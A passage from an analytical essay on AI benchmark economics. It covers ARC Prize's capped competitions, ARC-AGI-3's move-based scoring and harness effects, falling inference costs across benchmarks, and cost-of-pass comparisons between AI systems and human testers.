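The Grand Prize went unclaimed in 2024 and 2025, but that did not mean AI could not solve the puzzles. OpenAI's o3 passed 85 percent in the same month that ARC Prize announced there was no Grand Prize winner for 2024. Cost alone would have disqualified o3, since its high-compute run cost $456,000 and the Kaggle allowance that year was worth about $25, half the 2025 figure. Even at a lower cost, o3 would have been ineligible because the competition machines were offline and OpenAI had not released the model's parameters.

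For that reason, an unclaimed prize shows only that no team had entered a system that it was willing to publish and that scored 85 percent offline, on the specified chips, within 12 hours. It doesn't support a claim about AI in general, even at a fixed budget. MindsAI's result shows that the publication requirement excluded real entries. Someone who looked only at the 2024 prizewinners would have underestimated the best capped score by two points.

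The 2026 results also show that a score of 85 percent was possible within the hardware limit. Entrants had the same four chips for 12 hours in both years, and the best score rose from 24 to 91 percent. The 2025 entrants lacked a better model and better software to run it. Someone who said in 2025 that "no AI can reach 85 percent on $50 of computing" was right about that year's systems but wrong about what $50 of computing could ever achieve, and no one could have learned this from the competition at the time.

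Success under a cap is far more informative than failure. Chen's 91.25 percent refutes the claim that no AI system could score 85 percent on these puzzles on four L4s in 12 hours, and therefore also the claim that none could at any cost, and critics can't dismiss it as the result of heavy spending.

But it doesn't settle the claim about method, because the cap leaves training unrestricted. In December 2025 ARC Prize already believed that models were doing better on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 because their training data contained so many similar puzzles, though it could not say how much this helped. Keeping a puzzle secret stops a system from recalling the answer, but training on thousands of related puzzles may still help the system solve it.

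Entries that bring in little outside knowledge are better evidence on that point. CompressARC, which won third prize for papers in 2025, starts with an untrained network of 76,000 parameters and trains it on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes. It solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and about 4 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by the 2026 competition, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch had scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is higher than NVARC's winning score a year earlier but far below Chen's.

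### Two other contests with caps

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets launched in 2023, has a similar design. It offers $5 million for an openly shared model that performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and awards smaller progress prizes through Kaggle. In the second progress prize, which ended in 2025, entries ran offline on four L4 GPUs and had five hours to answer 50 problems. The winning team, from Nvidia, solved 34.

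The organisers also arranged for a preview version of o3 to be tested on contest problems with different amounts of compute. It solved most of them at the lower setting and nearly all at the highest, well ahead of the capped entries. An uncapped test like this is useful alongside a capped contest because it keeps people from mistaking the capped score, which shows what they can run for themselves, for the limit of what AI can do. o3 had much of its lead even at the lower setting, so the gap was due to the model at least as much as to the extra compute.

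The Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter set up in 2006, has stricter compute limits. Contestants compress a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia as far as they can, and Hutter pays for each improvement on the record. He thinks that compressing text well requires predicting it well, which takes something like understanding. Programs may use only one processor core, less than 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours.

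Unlike the ARC competitions, Hutter's contest adds the size of the decompression program to the size of the compressed file. Any knowledge that a contestant builds into the program therefore counts against the entry, including everything a model learned in training. Frieder's model, which would take up about 66 gigabytes at three bits per parameter, was small enough for the ARC competition. In Hutter's contest, it would make the entry about 66 times as large as the original file.

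## Can efficiency be scored without using money?

The competition caps let ARC Prize compare programs with each other, but a limit of four L4 GPUs can't be applied to people. For ARC-AGI-3, which it released in March 2026, ARC Prize chose a measure that applies to both people and machines. The test consists of simple games, and a system's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people playing the same game for the first time. The cost of computing does not affect the score.

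### Games without instructions

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press some of five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. The first level is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

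ARC Prize made 135 games: 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition. About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. It counts only a player's first run at a game, to measure learning and not memory.

### How moves become a score

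Let *h* be the number of moves a person needs for a level and *a* the number the system needs. The level score is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

If a person needs 10 moves to finish a level and the system needs 20, the system scores (10/20)² = 0.25, or 25 percent. A system that needs 100 moves scores 1 percent. Without the square, a system that took twice as many moves as a person would score 50 percent, which the designers thought too generous.

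The person in this formula is the median player, by number of moves, among those who completed the level. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but one lucky early choice could then set a standard that was hard to match. In April 2026 it switched to the median and raised the maximum level score from 100 to 115 percent, so that a very good result on one level can make up for a slightly poor result on another. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts the combined effect of these changes at about half a percentage point. The published formula allows a level score of up to about 132 percent, because it applies the 1.15 limit before squaring.

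Later levels count for more. For a game with *n* levels, the score is

(1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*),

with zero for any level the system does not finish. Suppose a system matches the human baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many moves on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47 percent. A further rule, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* illustrates with the same kind of game, limits a system that finishes only four levels to 10/15, or 67 percent, however well it plays them. The total score is the average over all games.

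A system that finished every level of every ARC-AGI-3 game in twice as many moves as the baseline would score 25 percent, so the score is not the share of games a system can win.

### What counting moves leaves out

The designers give three reasons for counting moves. The count penalises a system that blindly tries one thing after another. A system that makes fewer moves also needs less data and takes fewer risks, which matters when a wrong move can lose the game. And a move, unlike a token, is the same thing for a person and a machine. The first reason came partly from a preview competition in 2025, where the top two entries both explored as many possible moves as they could and hoped to come across a winning sequence.

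Counting moves also suits Chollet's experience-based definition of intelligence better than counting dollars does, since in these games experience comes from making moves.

ARC Prize counts the moves a system makes in the game, but nothing that happens between them. A system can reason for a million tokens, run programs, or draw 1,024 samples and take a vote, and the score will record one move. Counting moves therefore penalises brute force in the real game, but not in a copy of the game that the system writes for itself and searches exhaustively. *ARC-AGI-3* describes action efficiency as a single number that takes in data, time, compute and risk. That number reflects data and risk reasonably well, but it doesn't work for compute, because a system that spends a cent on each move gets the same score as one that spends a thousand dollars if they make the same moves.

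The human testers had less time to think. ARC Prize asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. It also paid them a bonus for winning but nothing extra for winning in few moves, so some of them could probably have used fewer moves if they had been paid to.

ARC Prize still uses money as a measure. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against the cost of producing the moves.

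### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the leading models at 0.50 percent, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.20 and xAI's Grok 4.20 at 0.10. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in another.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The other harness, called a provider adapter, uses features of the company's own service to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise the history when it gets long. The table below gives scores on the semi-private games. Faisal reported most of the later scores in December.

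| Model | Released | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | before the test | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists each model's best score without naming the harness. That figure is well above the model's standard score, so the model presumably used an adapter.

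A score of 62.7 percent is hard to interpret by itself. A system could get it by finishing every level with about 26 percent more moves than the baseline, or by failing some of the later levels and playing the rest perfectly. A score of 99.9 percent means that Astra finished every game, unless the private games are far longer than the public ones. The public games have six to ten levels, and the last level of a ten-level game is worth 18 percent of that game's score. Failing one such level in one of the 55 games would have lowered the total to 99.7 percent.

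Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that in the adapter run at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels it completed, and 51.7 percent fewer moves per level on average. The official score does not show most of this advantage because no game can score above 100 percent.

### Why more reasoning made the runs cheaper

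Users of Astra can set how much it reasons before it acts. In the standard harness, the highest setting cost the least of the four listed below, though every run cost more than the $10,000 limit on ARC Prize's leaderboard. With o3 on ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, using more computation per puzzle cost more.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Total cost | Per game | Adapter: score | Total cost | Per game |
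|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | $874 | 98.4% | $19,285 | $351 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | $740 | 99.9% | $18,817 | $342 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | $678 | 98.4% | $18,147 | $330 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | $475 | 98.6% | $17,332 | $315 |

ARC Prize explains that Astra solved games in fewer moves when it reasoned more, so the harness had to call the model less often. The cost of a run is the number of moves times the average cost of a move. If extra reasoning made each move cost 50 percent more but cut the number of moves by two thirds (invented figures), the run would cost half as much (1.5 × 1/3).

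Extra reasoning can save many moves because a player who understands a game can plan instead of experimenting. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the position. A player who doesn't understand the game keeps trying things, and each attempt costs money. To limit the expense, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. By then the system could score no more than 4 percent on that level anyway.

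o3's high-compute run had no such saving to make. It took 1,024 samples on every puzzle, however easy the puzzle was. In the games, a good decision early on makes later spending unnecessary, as it does in many ordinary jobs. The effect is much smaller with the adapter, where going from medium to maximum effort cut the cost by only 10 percent. Astra was already finishing almost everything at medium effort, so it had fewer wasted moves to save.

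### Fewer moves than a person, at a higher price

The table gives costs per game on the assumption that each total pays for one pass through the 55 semi-private games. This seems safe because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the cost on its leaderboard as the cost of a given run, and ARC Prize's comparison of the two harnesses treats each game at each effort level as a single case. If the totals covered several passes, the cost per game would be lower.

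ARC Prize paid its testers $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They got through about nine games per session, so a solved game cost $18 to $21. Astra's most cost-efficient run cost $315 per game, at least 15 times as much.

This comparison somewhat understates the cost of using people, because ARC Prize also paid testers when they failed. On the public games, testers succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. Including the failures, ARC Prize paid about $35 to $42 for each solved game. Astra solved nearly every game it played, so it cost roughly eight times as much as people per solved game. The semi-private games are harder, which would narrow the gap further if people fail them more often.

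So in the same run, Astra used fewer moves than people did but cost more money. Someone who had said in March that no AI system could learn unfamiliar games in as few moves as a person was wrong by September, but Astra had not yet refuted the claim that no AI system could do it as cheaply.

"As few moves as a person" is also a stricter standard than it sounds, because a system can score well below 100 percent and still play better than most people. momom2, a critic of the metric on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the baseline comes only from players who succeeded. On a hard final level, it may be the median of two or three people out of ten. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games. In the current version, the baseline is a median and a system that takes 20 percent more moves still earns 69 percent, so momom2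 overstates the problem in calling the metric close to a binary test of whether a system matches the best human.

### How much of the bill was due to the harness?

The standard harness, the software around the model, was already controversial before Astra. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of the two models and looked to their reasoning to explain their scores of 0.43 and 0.18 percent. OpenAI then examined similar replays of its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the harness explained much of its performance.

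OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the harness. It threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the history once the history grew beyond 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, which keep the reasoning and summarise a long history. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

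ARC Prize's own results with Astra support OpenAI's criticism of the test, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in making it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that when Astra solved a game in both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast in the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, which lets it remember its earlier work. That was 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness, so memory helped it far more than thinking harder about each move.

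ARC Prize had good reasons to use a plain harness. It wanted to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and it worried that a clever harness would add human knowledge of the games. It had seen this happen with a harness that Duke University researchers built around three of the public games. In a variant of one public game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent, while in another game the model scored 0 with or without it. That worry does not apply to OpenAI's two settings, which contain nothing about the games and are available to any developer.

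The two harnesses therefore suit different questions. The fair way to measure progress between models is to compare GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 62.7 percent, both in the standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared 7.8 with 99.9. The adapter result is better evidence of whether AI can play these games as efficiently as people, because nobody who wanted the games solved would delete the model's reasoning after every move, as the standard harness does.

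The adapter also cut Astra's cost by a third at maximum effort and by 60 percent at medium effort. The $48,090 cost of scoring 38.6 percent was mostly the cost of making the model start again at every move.

### Similar scores at very different prices

A better harness doesn't always save money. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction so that his coding agent would stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple script then reminded the agent of the goal and told it to continue, without giving it any new information about the game. The agent's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and the reasoning effort. It became more efficient by ARC Prize's measure, even though it used more tokens and so cost more to run. Rodionov could not tell how much of the gain came from better organisation and how much from the extra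 computation.

Systems with similar scores can also use very different numbers of tokens. Strands Agents, which develops a toolkit for building AI agents, cites research on a harness that keeps the game's history in a separate log and retrieves only the relevant parts. The harness used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses with similar scores.

The cheapest strong results came from the 2026 competition, which Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent. Frieder reached 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard with one graphics card in nine hours. His agents test their guesses about a game with short batches of moves, then save the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. Renting such a card for nine hours probably costs tens of dollars. Even if the run cost $100 and covered only 55 games, it would cost less than $2 per game, compared with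 the $13 or more that ARC Prize paid a tester just to try one.

If the average tester would also score about 48 percent on these games, Frieder's system played better than the average tester for much less money. The comparison leaves out the cost of training and of Frieder's engineering work. It also leaves out the advantage the system had from being built and tuned for this kind of game, which the testers didn't know existed when they started.

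## How quickly does an expensive success become cheap?

ARC-AGI-3 is too new to show how fast the cost of a success falls, but ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 have a longer record. Between December 2024 and July 2026, the cost of scoring above 85 percent on ARC-AGI-1 fell from thousands of dollars per puzzle to about two cents.

### Prices on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The table gives verified scores and costs per task on the semi-private puzzles. Most of the middle rows come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, which tracks ARC Prize's leaderboard up to February 2026. The last row comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, which reports results for a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

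| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, high-compute run | 87.5% | $4,560 | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3, low-compute run | 75.7% | $27 | – | – |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 | 33.6% | $0.23 |
| February 2026 | Land's solver | 94.5% | $11.40 | 72.9% | $38.99 |
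| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 | 68.8% | $3.64 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | $7.17 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | 61.4% | $0.04 |

ARC-AGI-2 came out after the o3 runs, so those rows have no score for it. ARC Prize also marks some of the costs on its leaderboard as provisional.

Record scores on ARC-AGI-2 became cheap very quickly. When Land wrote up his solver at the start of February 2026, its 72.9 percent was the highest verified score. By the end of the month, Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 12 points more at about a third of the cost. Two months earlier, Deep Think had cost $77.16 per task and scored 45.1 percent.

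### Did the cost really fall 390-fold in a year?

The most widely quoted figure compares o3's high-compute run with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored three points higher a year later:

$4,560 / $11.64 ≈ 390.

At the $20,000 per task that Chollet and colleagues gave for the same run, the fall would be more than 1,700-fold.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes most of the 390-fold fall to "reduced parallelism", meaning fewer samples per puzzle, and not to more efficient reasoning. It infers this from the difference between o3's two runs, so it is partly guessing about how GPT-5.2 Pro works. The guess is reasonable, though, as splitting the fall into two steps shows:

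| Step | Cost per task | Cost falls by a factor of | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with 1,024 samples to o3 with 6 | $4,560 to $27 | 170 | −12 points |
| o3 with 6 samples to GPT-5.2 Pro | $27 to $11.64 | 2.3 | +15 points |

OpenAI could take the first step in December 2024 just by changing a setting, but doing so lowered the score by 12 points. Getting those points back without paying for a thousand samples took a better model. The survey is therefore probably right about where most of the factor of 390 comes from, but wrong to treat this as evidence against more efficient reasoning, because a model that needs fewer attempts to get the right answer is reasoning more efficiently.

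The low-compute run is a fairer baseline. Gemini 3 Flash scored nine points higher than that run at 17 cents per task, about 1/160 of the cost. Going from six samples to one could have cut the cost by a factor of six at most, so fewer samples cannot explain the remaining factor of about 26. DeepSeek's model scored 13 points higher than the low-compute run at about 1/1,300 of the cost, which leaves a factor of over 200 that fewer samples cannot explain.

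### How fast prices fall on other tests

ARC-AGI may be unusual, since companies have had good reason to train their models for it. The research organisation Epoch AI measured how quickly the price per token fell for models that matched an earlier model's score on six other benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 did better on the same questions for 12 cents per million. Across all the scores Epoch AI tracked, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. It warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

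Prices per token overstate the fall if newer models write more tokens, as reasoning models do. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this by calculating what each model cost to run on a whole benchmark. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. For each benchmark they then fitted

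log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · *t*,

where *t* is time in years and logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a constant score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
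| Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The interval for software includes 1, so those data are consistent with no fall. The rate also depends heavily on the score. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest.

More recent estimates are similar or a little higher. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) estimated that the cost of a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. That September, Epoch AI reported a 13-fold fall over the previous year.

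Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found much slower declines by tracking price tiers instead of scores. Token prices halved about every 1.1 years for economy models and showed almost no steady decline for flagship models. These figures are consistent with the faster ones because a flagship model in 2026 can do far more than one from 2023, so its tokens may cost as much while any particular task costs much less.

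On ARC-AGI-1, cost fell at a rate of roughly 90-fold a year between o3's low-compute run and DeepSeek's model, well above these averages. Training on similar puzzles probably explains part of the difference. The cost of reaching high scores also tends to fall faster than the cost of reaching low ones, as it did on GPQA-Diamond, which may explain another part.

### Why the same result gets cheaper

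Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to offer them, so prices should stay close to the cost of computing. The fall in open-weight prices should therefore reflect better technology, and any extra fall across the whole market should reflect shrinking profit margins. Dividing the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware prices, about 30 percent a year, leaves the contribution of better algorithms. The contributions of the three causes in the table multiply to give the total, apart from rounding.

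| Cause | GPQA-Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| More competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |

"Algorithms" here covers everything technical except the chips, including better training data. Distillation is an important method, which trains a small model to imitate a large one so that each token takes less computation. Developers can also train models to reason more briefly. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 percent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months.

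Better software also gets more work out of the same chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Some of the saving on each answer comes from spending more on training. For example, a developer can train a small model for much longer than usual so that it matches a larger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold in such ways takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. This can easily be worthwhile for a model that answers billions of questions, but the price of each answer then doesn't fully reflect the extra training.

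### New records are still expensive

The price of matching an old record falls quickly, but the price of setting a new one has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model available at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year on their three benchmarks. Both trends can hold at once. If computing gets 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one did when it was set.

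About half of the improvement in GPQA-Diamond scores over time coincided with higher spending. The share was much smaller on the mathematics and software benchmarks, perhaps because those skills gained more from extra training, which does not directly make answers more expensive.

The ARC tests partly fit this pattern. The first scores above 85 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and above 70 percent on ARC-AGI-2 both came from systems that generated many candidate answers, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 cost over $300 per game. But the price of a first success has not risen steadily. Land's record on ARC-AGI-2 cost less than a hundredth as much per puzzle as o3's record on ARC-AGI-1, which is an easier test.

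### Is the hourly cost of AI agents rising?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether agents that do longer tasks are also getting more expensive per hour of work. He used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Ord defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of the model doing a task at its time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need. If time horizons and costs per task both triple, the hourly cost stays the same.

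METR published a chart of how each model's time horizon on a task grows with spending on the task. Every curve eventually flattens. Ord marked a "sweet spot" on each curve, where the hourly cost is lowest, and a "saturation point", beyond which 10 percent more spending adds less than 1 percent to the time horizon.

The hourly cost at the sweet spot ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. Near the top of their curves, Grok 4 cost about $13 an hour and o3 about $350, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that METR's trend partly reflected unsustainable spending.

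He acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. The chart covered only a few models, and he had not plotted their hourly costs against their release dates. METR had apparently estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the price of the older o1, so the true costs might be several times lower. This matters because o3 and GPT-5 were among the most expensive models on the chart.

Ord's method may also overstate hourly costs. The chart shows the time horizon a model reaches under a given spending limit per task. Raising the limit can lengthen the horizon by letting the model finish some tasks that are much longer than the horizon. In that case, Ord divides a budget large enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of perhaps an hour and a half.

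Epoch AI replied that every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available when it came out, so the analysis could not show how much cheaper the same work would later become. Its example was an AI system that can copy a complex web interface for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI added that the decline might slow because models below a certain size may never make good general agents, and distilled models seem to be more brittle and to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

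Ord and Epoch AI disagree less than they seem to. Ord expected that people would have to wait for the newest abilities to become affordable, and Epoch AI's figures can be used to estimate the wait. If costs fall tenfold per year, an agent that costs ten times too much at release becomes affordable a year later.

### The forecast that human-level scores would be prohibitive

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reached a more pessimistic conclusion about ARC-AGI-1. It fitted a line to the ten systems in its survey with published costs, none of which cost more than $44 per task:

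accuracy = α + β · log₁₀(cost), with β ≈ 0.15.

On this line, every tenfold increase in cost adds 15 percentage points. The survey concluded that reaching the human level of 100 percent by spending more would be "economically prohibitive".

The slope alone does not support that conclusion, because the cost of reaching 100 percent depends on the starting system. The survey lists all three systems below.

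| Starting point | Score | Cost per task | Cost of 100% at 15 points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high-compute run | 87.5% | $4,560 | $31,000 |
| o3, low-compute run | 75.7% | $27 | $1,100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 | $1.80 |

The last estimate is too optimistic, since Claude Opus 4.6 cost $1.88 and scored 93 percent. A straight-line projection cannot stay accurate near the top of the scale, where the remaining puzzles are the hardest. Still, anyone projecting from Gemini 3 Flash would have had little reason to call the cost of a human-level score prohibitive.

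The larger mistake was to treat α as fixed. The line combined systems from different years, but α rises as models improve, so the same money buys a higher score. Following the line down from o3's low-compute run to a cost of two cents gives a predicted score of 29 percent. DeepSeek's model scored 89 percent at that price 19 months later, so α had risen by about 60 points, which is more than any plausible increase in spending on o3 would have added to its score.

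The survey sets its standard at 100 percent because panels of people together solved every puzzle. It reports that the average person scores 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 60 percent on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's model beat both averages in July 2026, five months after the survey's data end, for two and four cents per task respectively. In November, a contest entry scored 91 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with about $50 of computing for the entire run. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, although the score is still below the survey's standard.

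The survey was discussing what more spending could achieve, and it recommended better algorithms instead. One of its examples solved 77.1 percent of the puzzles for $3.97 each by building a library of reusable programs. The recommendation was sound, but "prohibitive" was a poor description of the price, because better algorithms were already lowering it.

### How long "prohibitive" lasts

If a success costs *c* today and costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, it will fit a budget *B* after

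ln(*c*/*B*) / ln(*r*) years.

Suppose someone in December 2024 would have paid $10 per puzzle for the score that cost o3 $4,560. The wait depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in cost | Wait |
|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (lowest scores on GPQA-Diamond) | 11.5 years |
| 5-fold | 3.8 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years |
| 31-fold (highest scores on GPQA-Diamond) | 1.8 years |

The actual wait was at most 14 months, since Claude Opus 4.6 had beaten o3's score for $1.88 by February 2026. Extrapolating from even the fastest rate in the table would have put the date too late, partly because o3 took a thousand samples per puzzle, a very inefficient way to gain the last few points.

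Like any fixed-budget claim, a claim that some use of AI is prohibitively expensive needs a date. ARC Prize included one in December 2025, when it wrote that many tasks AI could automate cost too much "today" and that costs would come down. o3's high-compute run was prohibitively expensive for almost any practical purpose in December 2024, and repeating it in the same way still would be. But its price was a poor guide to what the same score would cost even two years later.

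## What would it mean to match the cost of a person?

People who call an AI success too expensive are usually comparing it with a cheaper way to do the work, most often paying a person. Some surveys of AI researchers include that comparison in their definition of human-level AI. The comparison requires two prices for the same work, and the price of a person is about as hard to determine as that of a model.

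### The cost of one correct answer

An operator whose system fails half the time has to pay for two attempts, on average, to get one success. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, turn this into a measure. Let *C* be the expected cost of one attempt at a problem and *R* the probability that the attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, a success takes 1/*R* of them on average, so the expected cost of one correct answer, the cost-of-pass, is

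*v* = *C* / *R*.

If the success rate is zero, *v* is infinite, because no amount of money will get a correct answer out of that system.

Erol and colleagues then find the "frontier", which is the lowest cost-of-pass among the available models, and add a human expert as another option. They assume that a qualified expert nearly always succeeds, so the expert's cost-of-pass is the fee. For a problem from the AIME, a hard school mathematics contest, they allow 12 minutes at up to $100 an hour, or $20. OpenAI's o1 cost 52 cents per attempt on these problems and got 72.5 percent right. With both o1 and the expert available, the average cost of a correct answer was $2.85. Most of that was probably the expert's fee for the few problems that o1 never solved.

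Comparing *v* with a person's fee also answers a practical question. Suppose an employer tries the model first and pays a person *H* only if the model fails. The expected cost is *C* + (1 − *R*)*H*, which is less than *H* exactly when

*C* / *R* < *H*.

So trying the model first saves money whenever its cost-of-pass is below the person's fee. This assumes the employer can recognise a wrong answer for free. If checking an answer costs *K*, the condition becomes (*C* + *K*) / *R* < *H*. For some work, *K* is larger than both *C* and *H*.

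When cost-of-pass leaves out the cost of checking answers, a model that guesses at random can get the best score. On a multiple-choice question with four options, it needs four attempts on average to get the right answer. Erol and colleagues told a small, cheap model to guess on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, and its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002. The lowest cost-of-pass for a model that tried to answer, with an expert as backup, was $8.07. But nobody would pay for four guesses without knowing which one was right. Erol and colleagues suggest remedies that include charging for failed attempts and requiring several successes in a row.

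### What the average hides in o3's case

The earlier figures for o3, about $35 per correct answer in the low-compute run and $5,200 in the high-compute run, only approximate the cost-of-pass. They come from dividing an average cost by an average success rate, as if all 100 puzzles were equally hard. For example, if each attempt costs $27 and a model always solves one puzzle but solves another only a tenth of the time, the cost-of-pass is $27 for the first and $270 for the second, an average of about $149. Dividing $27 by the average success rate of 55 percent gives only $49. If the model never solves the second puzzle, the true average is infinite, but the same method gives $54.

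o3's low-compute run missed 24 of the 100 puzzles, and a single run can't show whether more attempts would have solved them. So $35 is what each solved puzzle cost, not a price at which o3 would have solved any puzzle in the set. NVARC's winning entry in the 2025 competition is a more extreme case. It cost only 83 cents per correct answer, but it left three quarters of the puzzles unsolved, and nobody could have bought the rest at that price.

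The averaged figure also could not have favoured the high-compute run, whatever it scored. A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so spending more than 1/0.757, or about 1.3 times, as much per puzzle was bound to raise the cost per correct answer. The high-compute run spent 170 times as much. Erol and colleagues found the same effect on a small scale when they had ordinary models vote over three or four samples, which gave no economic benefit on any of their six test sets. The measure suits a buyer choosing between systems that can all do the job, but it is much less useful for finding out which jobs a system can do at all.

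### What does a person cost on ARC-AGI?

When ARC Prize announced the o3 result, it wrote that it had paid people roughly $5 per task. Three months later, when it launched ARC-AGI-2, it listed the cost of its human panel as $17 per task and added that the "true limit" for people was probably between $2 and $5.

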